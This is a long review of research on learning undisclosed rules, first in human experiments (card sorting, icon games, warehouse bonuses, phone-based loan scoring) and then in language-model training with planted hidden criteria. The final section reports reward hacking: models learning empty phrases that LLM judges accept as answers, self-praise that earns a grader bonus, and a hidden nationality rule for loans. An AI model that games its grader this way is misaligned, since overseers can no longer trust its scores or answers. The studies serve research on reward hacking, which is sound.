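Practice may explain why Levine and Halff found much more memory than the early card experiments did. Workload also matters. In experiments by Restle and Emmerich, which Kenoyer reviews, people with more than one problem switched between them from trial to trial. People with one or two problems learned faster than people with three or six.

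### The icon game

Song and colleagues' icon game was a harder search than the card tasks because its feedback was unreliable and up to three dimensions were relevant. Each of the 102 participants played 18 games of 30 trials, three of each of six types. The types differed in how many dimensions were relevant and whether the participant knew that number. The chance of a reward rose in equal steps from 20% when the icon had no rewarding features to 80% when it had all of them. Players could leave a dimension open for the computer to fill at random. Random play earned a reward on 40% of trials in every type of game, so participants could not infer from the initial reward rate how many dimensions were relevant.

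Song and colleagues compared the players with a nearly optimal program, a neural network that tracked the probability of every rule and had learned from practice which icons to build. The players earned 87% as much as the program in games with one relevant dimension, 89% with two and 95% with three. They earned less and improved more slowly with each additional dimension, but the program's earnings fell even more because 30 noisy outcomes contain too little information about a complicated rule. The percentages are less impressive than they look, because nobody can expect a reward on more than 80% of trials, so even a player who built icons at random would earn at least half as much as the program.

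Players earned less when they weren't told how many dimensions were relevant, but only in the three-dimension games, where they also identified fewer of the rewarding features. In the one-dimension games, players without this hint earned no less and found the rewarding feature about as often, but they were much more likely to report that a feature in another dimension also mattered.

The game gives a player little reason to correct that mistake. Suppose only red matters, but a player believes that red and circle both matter. Red circles earn a reward 80% of the time, the highest rate possible, so the outcomes never contradict the belief. To discover that shape is irrelevant, the player would have to build a red square, which looks like a needless risk. Players who knew that only one dimension mattered did keep changing their icons late in the game, when they were already earning rewards often,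 apparently to find out which feature produced them.

The researchers also used the choices to compare theories of how people search. They fitted four models to 17 of each participant's games and scored each model by the probability it assigned to the person's choices in the game left out. Players could select one of three features or nothing in each dimension, so random guessing among the 64 combinations would score about 0.016. The ideal Bayesian learner scored lowest, at 0.045. Incremental value learning scored 0.118, serial hypothesis testing 0.160, and a hybrid of those two methods 0.202.

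Hypothesis testing contributed most to explaining players' choices when they knew that one dimension mattered. When they knew that two or three mattered, it contributed less and value learning contributed more. When players weren't told the number, the balance between the two methods stayed fairly stable whatever the true number was. Players thus adapted their strategy to what they knew in advance, and hardly at all to what they could have learned from the outcomes. Those who relied more on learned values earned somewhat more, though only in games with two or three relevant dimensions, and those who relied more on hypothesis testing answered somewhat faster.

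None of the four models kept a short list of possible rules, so the hybrid's success doesn't prove that people consider only one rule at a time. Levine's results suggest that people do keep such a list, and Berger (1974), in *Measures of Information Processing in Concept Identification*, found that most of 34 undergraduates tried to process all the dimensions at once. The hybrid also failed to predict how many features players would select.

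People can discover a rule suddenly even when feedback is noisy. In *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* (Schlegelmilch, Dinu and colleagues, 2025), 44 people chose between pairs of butterflies or humanoid figures and got feedback that was right 80% of the time. In one problem, a combination of two dimensions determined the correct choice. The other problem had no rule, so participants had to memorize every figure. The average learning curves for the two problems were nearly identical, but individuals went from reliably better than guessing to 80% accuracy in about five trials with a rule and about 28 without one.

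Once participants solved the problem, they hardly reacted to misleading outcomes, and when they used a rule, they also stopped looking at the irrelevant dimension. The instructions told them whether to look for a rule or to memorize, which may have made the contrast sharper than if they had chosen their own method.

### What people expect to matter

In the 1966 card experiment, the shape rule and the dot rule were equally simple, but students made almost twice as many errors before finding the dot rule. Trabasso and Bower attributed such differences to salience, meaning how likely a student is to consider a dimension. Salience matters for a person much as the baseline rate does for a model in training, since both describe how often the learner tries the right thing before being rewarded for it.

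Recent experience changes these expectations. In an earlier experiment by Levine, which Kenoyer describes, colour decided the answer in 12 problems in a row and a letter decided it in the next 12. Students tested colour more and more often over the first 12 problems, then much less after the thirteenth, the first in which colour no longer decided the answer. They came to test the letter just as quickly, although nobody had announced the change.

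Some expectations may be much more general. In *An inductive bias for slowly changing features in human reinforcement learning*, Hedrich, Schulz and colleagues (2024) asked whether people learn more easily from things that change slowly, since useful signals in the world tend to change more slowly than noise. The 295 participants saw coloured shapes and could accept each one for an unknown number of coins or reject it for a fixed 50. In each block, either the colour or the shape determined the payment for accepting. One of the two changed gradually from trial to trial, while the other changed abruptly.

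In the largest of the three samples, people earned 270 coins more than chance per block when the slow feature mattered (66% accuracy) and 243 when the fast one did (65%). The smallest version of the task, which had fewer trials and no preview of how the features changed, showed a similar but statistically non-significant trend. Pooled over all three samples, the advantage for the slow feature was small but reliable, though it did not carry over consistently to a later test with new colours and shapes. Whether a feature is obvious or inconspicuous affects learning speed far more than a bias of this size.

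People's expectations about how complex a rule will be could also affect how they learn it. When Song and colleagues' players didn't know how many dimensions the rule involved, the model that best fit their behavior gave complex rules a higher starting probability than simple ones. This is consistent with the players' tendency to credit features that had no effect.

### People who do not find the rule

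Many participants never learn, and published learning speeds often leave them out. Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision*, changed the reward probabilities of four coloured shapes every 48 trials without warning. The 64 of 92 participants who did better than chance took about 15 trials to reach their best performance after a change. The researchers suspect that the other 28, whom this figure leaves out, gave up because the task was too difficult.

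Hedrich and colleagues kept 138 of the 195 people in their largest sample after applying exclusion criteria that included a minimum level of performance. Song and colleagues excluded only four people for poor results, but they had already turned away anyone who could not pass a test on the instructions.

Even people who can learn such tasks often fail to learn the rule within a single block of choices. Balcarras and Womelsdorf (2016), in *A Flexible Mechanism of Rule Selection Enables Rapid Feature-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave 37 people blocks of 15 to 25 choices between coloured shapes. In some blocks either colour alone or shape alone predicted the reward, and in others each shape always came in the same colour. Five people never learned. The other 32 learned in about 60% of their blocks, by a lenient standard that required an upward trend and above-chance performance at the end.

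It is less clear what separates people who find the rule from those who don't. In a complex sorting task, Schlag-Rey and Suppes, in *Higher-order dimensions in concept identification*, found that people who solved the problem and those who didn't changed their hypotheses in similar ways from one trial to the next, and differed only in the overall course of their search. Trabasso and Bower cite two experiments in which a period of random feedback slowed later learning of a real rule. The delay was about the same whether the random period was short or long, as one would expect if people wrongly reject the right dimension and then forget the rejection after a while.

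All these participants had a lot of help. The students in the card experiments knew that a rule existed and had heard a full description of every dimension, and Halff's students also had to recite the dimensions and their values. Song and colleagues gave their players three practice games with the rule revealed. Balcarras and Womelsdorf told people only to collect as many positive results as possible, but the figures on their screen differed in little besides colour and shape. The experiments measure only how people search through characteristics they can already tell apart, which Kenoyer distinguishes from learning to notice a characteristic for the first time.

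These experiments also can't show how long someone would take to suspect a hidden rule, because finding the rule is the whole task. A person asked to write five sentences about exercise without commas, and paid a little extra for mentioning silver without being told, would have another goal and a plausible explanation for every change in the score. That person would probably need far more than the 12 to 20 outcomes seen in the card experiments. There could be thousands of candidate words to consider instead of ten rules, and the writer might never start looking.

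### Acting on a rule before being able to state it

Most of these studies inferred what people knew from their choices. Asking people directly has problems too. Verplanck, a psychologist who then believed that learning was incremental, took part in such tasks himself and noticed that he kept forming hypotheses, but watching himself gave him few clues about how he was learning. Hislop (1970) found that stating a rule before or after sorting changed which cues people tried, so asking about the rule can alter the learning it is meant to measure. Whether the stated rules fully described the cues people used depended on how hard the figures were to describe.

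The best-known evidence that people act on a hidden rule before they can state it comes from the Iowa Gambling Task. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) had ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the front of the brain draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 in play money per card and two paid $50, but the losses in the $100 decks outweighed the winnings. The researchers questioned the players and recorded how much they sweated.

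The healthy players first expressed a hunch about the decks at around the fiftieth card. By then they had already begun to sweat before choosing from a bad deck and to favour the good ones. Three of the ten never described the game correctly but still chose well. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious signals guide decisions before conscious knowledge does.

Maia and McClelland (2004) asked 20 people more specific questions. Players who chose well nearly always reported knowledge that justified their choices, and their answers identified the better decks more reliably than their choices did. This removes the main reason for thinking that people choose well before they know which decks are better, but it doesn't show that the knowledge caused the choices. The repeated questions about each deck may also have led players to work out things they would otherwise have left vague, as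 Hislop's results suggest. The same objection applies to Fernie and Tunney's later finding that knowledge comes before good choices.

Berry and Broadbent made a similar claim about control tasks in *On the Relationship Between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984). Participants ran a simulated sugar factory by setting the size of its workforce, and tried to keep output at a target. On a scale from 1 to 12, the hidden relation was

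new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random change of −1, 0 or 1

People knew the target but not how the workforce affected output, so the task differs slightly from finding a hidden scoring rule. With practice they controlled the factory better, but they did not get better at answering written questions about what a given workforce would produce. Explaining how the workforce affected output improved their answers but not their control. People who controlled the factory well tended to do worse on the questions.

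Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offered an explanation that does not require people to learn a rule unconsciously. If the target is 9 and output is already 9, a workforce of 9 keeps it there, apart from the random changes. A good controller therefore sees the same few situations repeatedly, while a poor one encounters many and can answer questions about more of them. Dienes and Fahey (1995) likewise found that people did best in situations they had already met, as though they were looking up what had worked before.

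On this reading, the participants had no general rule to state, so asking them for one would not reveal what they had learned. They could keep a factory on target by remembering a few cases, just as the icon players could earn the maximum reward while believing that an irrelevant shape mattered.

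## Studies of undisclosed pay and scoring rules

Unlike participants in laboratory tasks, people who work for a bonus or apply for a loan may not be looking for a hidden rule. Economists have studied how people respond when nobody tells them what determines their pay, and when they know the rule but have to work out its consequences themselves.

### Learning from payoffs alone

Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in a Black Box*, paid people for their choices without explaining how the choices produced the money. In each round a player received 40 coins, decided how many to contribute, and then saw the resulting payoff. The experimenters had placed the player in a group of four, with new partners every round, and calculated

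payoff = (e ÷ 4) × coins contributed by all four + coins the player kept

where e was either 1.6 or 6.4 for all 20 rounds of a game. A contributed coin therefore returns 0.4 coins to its owner in the low-return game and 1.6 coins in the high-return game. Whatever the others do, a player earns most by contributing nothing in the first game and all 40 coins in the second. The worst choice costs 24 coins a round, or 3.6 pence.

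In half of the sessions, 124 people played both games before anyone had explained this kind of game to them. Nax and colleagues compared what these players did after a success (a payoff at least as high as in the previous round) and after a failure.

| | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 33% | 23% |
| Average size of a change, in coins | 9.2 | 11.4 |
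| Average next change after raising the contribution | −1.6 | −6.5 |
| Average next change after lowering the contribution | +2.5 | +5.5 |

After a success, players were more likely to repeat their choice, and if they changed it, they changed it by less. On average they partly reversed whatever change they had just made, but they reversed much more of it if their payoff had fallen. Searching like this doesn't require a theory of the game. Players who knew the rules had the same tendencies, so this may be a general way of searching that people use even when they understand the situation.

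In the low-return game, average contributions fell almost as fast as in earlier studies where players knew the rules, so twenty outcomes were enough to move the group in the right direction. Many players kept searching, though. Over all rounds, they changed their contribution 72% of the time, by about 10 coins on average. Matching the informed players is also a modest achievement, because informed players may contribute out of fairness even when it costs them money.

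The game is hard partly because other players' choices hide the effect of a player's own. Suppose the other three players contribute random amounts between 0 and 40 coins. A player who changes their contribution by 10 coins in the right direction gains 6 coins from the change, but sees their payoff rise only about 70% of the time in the low-return game. In the high-return game, where the other players' coins affect the payoff four times as much, it rises only about 55% of the time.

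The players changed their contributions in steps of around 10 coins, which taught them less than larger changes would have. Someone who contributed all 40 coins in one round and none in the next would earn more from the better choice about 98% of the time in the low-return game and 70% of the time in the high-return game.

### Workers who know the rule but miss a consequence

Workers in a warehouse that fills online orders scanned every item they collected and earned a weekly bonus based on their speed relative to a target, which was initially fixed. For *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (2023), Abeler, Huffman and Raymond worked with the firm to change how it set targets for some of the staff.

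The first trial included 1,294 new workers. For 631 of them, chosen at random, speed in weeks 4 to 6 earned an immediate bonus and also counted for half of their personal target for weeks 7 to 9. The other half was the average speed of experienced workers. Suppose the current target and the experienced workers' average are both 100 items an hour. Someone who works at 110 is 10% above target at first, but their next target is 105, so the same speed is then less than 5% above it. A worker who expects this has a reason to slow down in weeks 4 to 6, which economists call the ratchet effect.

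The firm explained the arrangement in detail, so the criterion was not strictly hidden. The workers only had to realize that working faster now would cost them money later. Abeler and colleagues call such a consequence shrouded if workers act as though it did not exist, and on average these workers acted that way. They were 0.1% slower than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% slower to 1.0% faster. A model of fully rational workers predicted a slowdown of at least 5.5%.

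The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the prediction depends on assumptions about the workers, such as how much they dislike effort and how much they worry about dismissal. Indifference to money is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Output had risen by about 12.5% when the firm first introduced bonuses with fixed targets, judging by a comparison with a second warehouse.

A second trial, with 1,447 workers, lasted ten months and based each new target on the speed of several workers together. This time the slowdown was 1.0%. The slowdown grew somewhat over the ten months, but the increase was not statistically significant.

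Abeler and colleagues then used an online task to find out why so many workers missed the incentive. The participants came from the same warehouse, but slow work online could not get them dismissed. Some faced the warehouse scheme and others a simpler one that also penalized early speed. The warehouse scheme had three features that the simpler one lacked:

- It described the penalty in terms of targets and left workers to translate it into money.
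- It made the pay for each later unit of work depend on earlier speed, which is harder to reason about than a fixed deduction.
- It included variation in the targets that had no bearing on the decision but could distract from it.

Workers responded little to the penalty under the warehouse scheme, even with feedback. They responded more under the simpler scheme, and their response grew with feedback until their speed was very close to the predicted optimum. Another experiment, with workers from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, tested the three features separately. Each one made people act more as if the penalty did not exist.

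The workers also described what they thought was the best strategy. Only 19% mentioned the later penalty under the warehouse scheme, compared with 44% under the simpler one. Even when average behaviour was close to optimal, more than half of the workers did not mention the incentive. Some may have acted on it without being able to state it, or the question may have been too open to bring out what they knew. The dispute over the Iowa Gambling Task concerns the same two possibilities.

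People who noticed the penalty tended to score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short measure of whether people overlook the subtler parts of a problem. Workers who recognized it online had also slowed down more in the warehouse, which suggests that the online task partly reflected behaviour at work.

Abeler and colleagues estimated what fraction of the later cost the workers took into account, and found that behaviour did not change in proportion to that fraction. Someone who overlooks even a small part of the cost may still work much faster than the optimum. This complicates any attempt to measure learning from behaviour, because people can learn a good deal about an incentive before their behaviour reflects it.

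### Phone users scored by an algorithm

Some lenders in Kenya use algorithms that analyse applicants' phone use to decide on small loans. Lenders often keep such rules secret to make them harder to game. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) used an app that imitated the lenders' software to measure how much this secrecy matters. The app recorded the phone use of 1,557 people and gave them a new challenge each week. One challenge offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income.

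Some participants learned only which characteristic the app was looking for and how much they could earn. Others also saw the payment formula and could try out different amounts of phone use in a calculator. In an example from the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the payment started at 200 shillings and rose by 5 for every 10 calls a person made. It fell by 1 for every 10 texts they sent, and by another 1 for every 10 texts they sent or received in the evening.

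Across all the challenges of this kind, 75.4% of the estimated effects were in the rewarded direction when people knew the formula, compared with 38.5% when they didn't. In the high-income challenge, one formula rewarded outgoing calls and penalized outgoing texts. People who saw it made about 14 more calls than usual and sent about 18 fewer texts, while those who didn't see it made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 13 more texts.

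None of those four changes was statistically significant, and neither were most of the effects behind the overall percentages. If people had ignored the challenges, about half of the effects would still have been in the rewarded direction by chance. The 38.5% figure is therefore good evidence that people failed to guess the formulas, but weaker evidence that they shared a mistaken theory about them.

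The formulas were hard to guess because they came from weak statistical patterns. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income among the participants, and nothing about earning a good salary suggests that evening texts should count against a person. The formulas resembled the bonus for "silver" in this respect, although participants had a hint about the purpose of the score.

Disclosure also made the scores less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues compared each payment with the amount the person would have received if it had been based on their true characteristics. The typical error was $3.78 with undisclosed formulas and $4.64 with disclosed ones, an increase of 23%. With disclosed formulas designed to anticipate gaming, the error was only 9.3% higher than with the ordinary undisclosed formulas.

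The experiment can't show how long people would take to discover a formula. The app paid after the week ended, so participants in their first undisclosed challenge had to choose their behaviour before seeing any outcome. The researchers spread these challenges over eight weeks and several characteristics, and never gave anyone an undisclosed challenge about a characteristic whose formula that person had already seen. Even someone who took part every week would have seen at most eight outcomes, fewer than most of the card sorters needed to learn a much simpler rule.

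A more determined learner can create outcomes deliberately. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who studied a lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, and worked out its algorithm. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. An ordinary borrower has one phone history and little reason to experiment with it, but the fraudster could compare many histories at once, much as a training algorithm compares the rollouts in a group. Unlike the algorithm, he could also choose which differences to test. This is a single anecdote, and without the number of loan applications, we can't estimate how many outcomes he needed.

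### Learning a rule from other people

People can also learn a hidden rule from someone who has already found it, or pool their outcomes with others. If the same rule applies to all of them, ten colleagues who compare their pay each month have ten times as many outcomes to learn from as someone who sees only their own.

The experiments on pay provide only indirect evidence about whether people can work out a hidden rule by watching others. In the black-box game, Nax and colleagues hid other players' choices and payoffs. In another version, players saw what everyone in their group had earned, and their contributions changed less erratically from round to round. But these players also knew the rules, so the result does not show that people can learn a hidden rule this way.

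The ten-month warehouse trial gave workers the opportunity and a motive to share what they knew. Because several workers' speeds determined the next target, anyone who understood the scheme had a reason to persuade the others to slow down. If anyone did, it had little effect, as output fell by only 1.0%. When the researchers later tested warehouse workers online, most still did not respond to the penalty as they should have.

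However, this is weak evidence against social learning. Sharing a target also reduces each person's influence on it, so a worker who understood the scheme but expected the others to keep working fast had less to gain from slowing down. A small response could mean that the insight did not spread, or that it spread but workers did not act on it.

### Why learning looks slower outside the laboratory

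The card sorters needed roughly 12 to 20 outcomes to find a rule, while most warehouse workers overlooked an incentive for months. Much of this difference disappears when we count only the outcomes that could have revealed the part of the rule people did not know.

| Experiment | What people knew | Relevant outcomes before the behaviour measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nax and colleagues, low-return game | Their own choices and payoffs | Up to 19 | Contributions fell towards the best choice |
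| Abeler and colleagues, first trial | The full rule, but not what it implied | None | 0.1% slower, against at least 5.5% predicted |
| Abeler and colleagues, second trial | The full rule, but not what it implied | Target changes over ten months | 1.0% slower |
| Björkegren and colleagues, undisclosed | The characteristic and the maximum payment | None in a first challenge | 38.5% of effects in the rewarded direction |

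A warehouse worker scans many items in three weeks but learns mainly about the current bonus from them. The drawback of working fast appears only when a new target arrives. In the first trial, the researchers measured speed in weeks 4 to 6, before anyone had received a target based on their own work. That trial tested whether people could foresee a consequence from a description, so it provides little evidence of how fast they learn from experience.

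Delay is only part of the explanation, because the online workers received feedback and still responded little to the warehouse scheme. They also had to connect the feedback to the right cause, which is even harder in the warehouse itself. A worker whose bonus falls in week 7 might blame a different part of the building, heavier products or a tiring week before suspecting their speed a month earlier. By contrast, a student who hears "wrong" after sorting a card has only a few features of that card to reconsider.

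Players in the black-box game learned at a speed closer to that seen in the laboratory, and they had most of the same advantages. They received one payoff right after each choice and had only one number to adjust. Their outcomes were noisy, but they didn't have to work out which of their actions mattered.

Field learning also looks slower because the warehouse figures include people who never learned, while many laboratory learning speeds exclude them. A 1.0% slowdown could mean that every worker responded slightly, or that a few responded fully and the rest not at all. The second possibility fits the finding that workers who recognized the penalty online had slowed down more at work.

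Longer experience does not necessarily close the gap. Abeler and colleagues point to earlier research on taxes, mobile phone use and frequently purchased products, in which people had chances to learn but shrouded features still affected their behaviour. Paying an overlooked charge gives a shopper no reason to look for a mistake, so they pay it again on the next visit.

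## Training experiments with a planted criterion

Researchers who train a language model can choose a hidden criterion, keep it out of every prompt and record each response that satisfies it. This avoids much of the guesswork in the studies of pay, where it was hard to tell which outcomes a person could have learned from. The planted criteria include single words, friendly closing phrases and a rule about nationality. The models had between 1 and 8 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards.

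### Common words spread faster than rare ones

Prime Intellect chose planted words that Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, already used at different rates. It asked the model for a story about an ancient forest, without the conditions on commas and sentence counts in its other prompts. When it rewarded several words at once, those that best suit a forest spread fastest. It then trained the model separately for each word, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

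| Planted word | Baseline rate | Steps until half the stories contained it | Outcomes, if the batch counts rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 1,408 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 2,304 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 5,632 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 5,760 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Not reached (47.7% at step 100) | More than 12,800 |

"Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as many steps to learn. The square-root formula for rare features predicts a ratio of 5.7, and the 1/p0 rule predicts 25. "Tuesday" took longer than the square-root formula predicts, which was about 64 steps to reach half the stories. This is consistent with small groups slowing the learning of a very rare word.

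The baseline rates are rough. All are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect checked 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. A word found once in 640 stories could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The company gives a single number for each word and mentions no repeat runs, so each row probably comes from one run. It published the experiments to launch a programme of sponsored research and kept them small on purpose. One run took 30 minutes and cost $0.64.

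Prime Intellect concludes that a word's rarity delays learning but never prevents it. Its results support this down to roughly one response in 640. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that much rarer behaviour can go unlearned for an entire run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems and used other language models as judges, most of which sometimes accepted an empty phrase in place of an answer. The original model wrote such phrases in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The team found no exploitation in three control runs of 300 steps, in which it had done nothing to make the phrases more common.

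To study how the phrases spread, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the habit as well. Before the reward-based training, they replaced between 0.3% and 4% of a set of example answers with each phrase and fine-tuned the model on the set. They then estimated how many rewards each phrase would earn per step of 256 rollouts. In the main runs, no phrase that began with fewer than about two rewards per step took off. But in three later runs with only two planted phrases, one that began with 0.9 to 1.5 rewards per step took off after the other and had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted this phrase more often than the one it replaced. Lyu and colleagues defined onset as a rise of five percentage points in wrong but accepted responses with a given phrase, sustained over two evaluations. Among the phrases that took off in the main runs, doubling the initial number of rewards roughly halved the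 steps to onset. By onset, each of these phrases had earned between 234 and 804 rewards.

The count is similar for the forest stories. If each word's share grew exponentially from its baseline rate, then by the time it reached 50% the model had earned the bonus about 320 times for "forgotten" and "midnight", and 560 to 600 times for "ocean" and "copper". Part of the agreement may be luck, because the two studies define onset differently and Prime Intellect's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 100 times higher.

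### A long quiet phase and a fast rise

Prime Intellect describes three phases in its experiments with "silver". At first, almost no responses contain the word. The share that do then climbs to about half within roughly 20 steps. In the last phase, it stays above half and approaches 100%. In one run the share passed half at step 64, so it would have stayed near zero for about the first two thirds of those steps.

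In every run where most responses came to use the word, the bonus varied most within two steps of the point where half the responses earned it. A yes/no score always varies most at that point, so this peak in variation adds no evidence beyond the curve showing the share of responses that earned the bonus. The company treats the peak as the moment when the learning signal is strongest.

Rewarding one word also changed how often other words appeared. When "Tuesday" earned the bonus, the frequency of "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Prime Intellect suggests that the model switched from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits more naturally. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, because a copper key fits into the kind of story the model was already writing. Someone who looked only at the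 stories from the "Tuesday" run could easily have concluded that the grader rewarded "iron".

### Competition from the stated task

How developers score the stated task also affects how fast a hidden criterion spreads. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden bonus the same and changed only how the visible conditions counted towards the score.

| How the visible conditions counted | Visible score during training | Steps until half the responses earned the hidden bonus |
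|---|---|---|
| Credit only for passing every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counted | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Credit for passing any one check | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread faster when the stated task was far too hard or far too easy. The company describes this as competition between the two rewards, which follows from how the group-relative advantage is calculated. If every response fails the visible conditions, or every response passes them, the visible scores are equal and all the variation in a group comes from the bonus. In the earlier example, the one rollout in eight that contained "silver" therefore had an advantage of about +2.6. If the visible scores had varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, an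 otherwise average response containing "silver" would have had an advantage of only about +1.5, and a response without the word could also have scored well by meeting the visible conditions.

This doesn't explain every difference in the table. Tasks that were too hard and tasks that were too easy should have had much the same effect but didn't, and there is no obvious reason why averaging seven checks delayed the word more than averaging all of them. If each row is a single run, these differences may be due to chance. The run that averaged all the checks crossed the halfway mark at step 58, and a run in another experiment with what appears to be the same set-up crossed it at step 64.

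A rule that forbids the hidden word can also fail to keep it out of responses. Prime Intellect added a condition that no word in the response could contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver", but the word spread through the responses more readily than before. So many English words contain a "v" that most responses probably broke the rule anyway, so adding "silver" would have brought no further penalty. The company explains the result differently, saying that the extra condition limited how far the visible score could rise and so left the bonus as the main way to improve.

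Easy tasks had the opposite effect in the experiments with empty phrases. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the mathematics problems were hard or easy for the model. In seven pairs, an empty phrase spread in the run with hard problems, and none spread in any run with easy ones. The two results are compatible because "silver" earns a bonus on top of the task score, which raises the total reward even when the task is easy. An empty phrase replaces the answer and earns the same reward as a correct one, so it offers little to a model that can already solve the problem. An accepted phrase had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones, because most other responses in its group had failed.

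The hidden feature may also help or harm performance on the stated task. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on health questions and instruction-following tasks. One language model scored each response against a list of quality criteria, and a second added 0.5 to the score if it found the one feature planted for that run.

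The team also checked whether the feature was more common in good or poor responses during the first 60 steps. They divided the odds that a good response contained it by the odds that a poor response did, so a ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses.

| Planted feature | Health: onset step (odds ratio) | Instructions: onset step (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or polite phrases | 68 (1.02) | Not learned |
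| Particular words | 91 (0.91) | 116 (1.09) |
| A fixed three-part format | Not learned | 301 (0.86) |
| Praise of its own answer | 460 (0.57) | 478 (0.53) |

Features that tended to appear in poor responses took much longer to spread. This fits the covariance rule, because a response that praised itself gained the bonus but tended to lose points for quality. But six successful runs are too few to rule out other causes. The features may have differed in baseline rate, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the model never learned two of them because they were rare.

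Onset means roughly that 16% to 24% of responses earned the bonus and that the feature had become common among the highest-scoring ones. The exact threshold made little difference for most features, but for the three-part format the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. This format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. It was also hard to produce. When asked for it directly, the untrained model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A prediction based only on a feature's initial frequency would miss the format's slow rise.

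Learning the hidden criterion also made the models worse at the stated task. On a separate test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted feature, and 23.7 after learning to praise itself. On health questions, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

### Instructions that mention the criterion indirectly

Prime Intellect also tested whether an added instruction could slow the spread of "silver". It compared two sizes of Llama 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion weights.

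| Added instruction | Halfway step, 1B model | Halfway step, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimize for any scoring patterns | 51 | Not within 100 steps |

The ban on metals sped up learning in both models. The company suggests that mentioning metals raises the probability of related words more than "do not" lowers it. In terms of the theory, the ban would then have raised the baseline rate of "silver". Counting how often each model wrote "silver" under the ban before training would test this.

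Permission to exploit the scoring had opposite effects in the two models, so these results don't show how it affects models in general. The company argues that the larger model learns the hidden word more slowly because it has more capacity for the stated task. But without an added instruction, the two models differed by only two steps.

### Models that think before they answer

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether a language model finds a hidden bonus more easily when it writes out its reasoning before responding. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary user requests, one that wrote a plan first and one that answered directly. A reward model scored the responses, and the researchers added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of its scores, to any response containing "absolutely". The outcome counts below are correct only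 if they used the same batch size as in their main experiments, 64 prompts with eight responses each.

| Step | Outcomes | Rollouts with "absolutely", no thinking | Rollouts with "absolutely", thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 20,480 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 35,840 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 51,200 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model learned sooner even though it had used "absolutely" less often before training, so its baseline rate can't explain the lead. A plan might let the model settle on an enthusiastic tone, which would make the word more likely throughout the response, but the experiment doesn't test this. It compares only one training run of each kind, and by step 100 the two models were almost equal.

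Both models needed far more outcomes than expected from the forest stories. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and appeared in half the stories after about 2,300 outcomes, while "absolutely" started at 3% in the model without thinking and took more than 35,000. Bhaskar and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times lower than the one used for the forest stories. They also added their bonus to scores that already varied from response to response, which diluted its effect. If the scores for a single prompt varied about as much as scores overall, the word raised a response's advantage by only about 0.5.

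### A hidden rule for approving loans

A planted word is added to a response that may otherwise be good, but in *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a write-up of preliminary research, the hidden criterion determined which answer counted as correct. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, read short descriptions of people applying for a $5,000 loan. Its instructions were to assess whether each applicant was likely to repay, explain its reasoning, and then approve or reject the application. In the first experiment, the model was rewarded for approving any Canadian and rejecting any American. Nationality was unrelated to income or expenses, so a model that ignored it would have been right about half the time.

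The model learned the rule within about 150 steps. In a test on 2,000 new applicants, it followed the rule about 99.5% of the time. The results were essentially the same when the reward was for approving Americans instead.

The published settings give an estimate of 19,200 outcomes over the 150 training steps, if the researchers used one device and the batch size counts responses. Each device processed batches of 32, and the software combined four batches into one update, so each step contained 32 × 4 = 128 responses. The model wrote eight responses for each applicant, so each step covered 16 applicants. Two devices would double the total, and if the batch size counts applicants, the total would be eight times as large.

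This task resembles the card-sorting experiments more closely than the planted-word tasks do, because the applicants differed in seven characteristics, one of which determined the answer, and the feedback was reliable. Students needed roughly 12 to 20 outcomes to find a rule among five dimensions, about a thousandth of what the model needed. Some of that gap arises because the students knew they were looking for a rule, while the model's instructions pointed it towards repayment. The gap may also be overstated because the write-up gives only the point by which the model had learned the rule, and the model may have started to favour Canadians much earlier.

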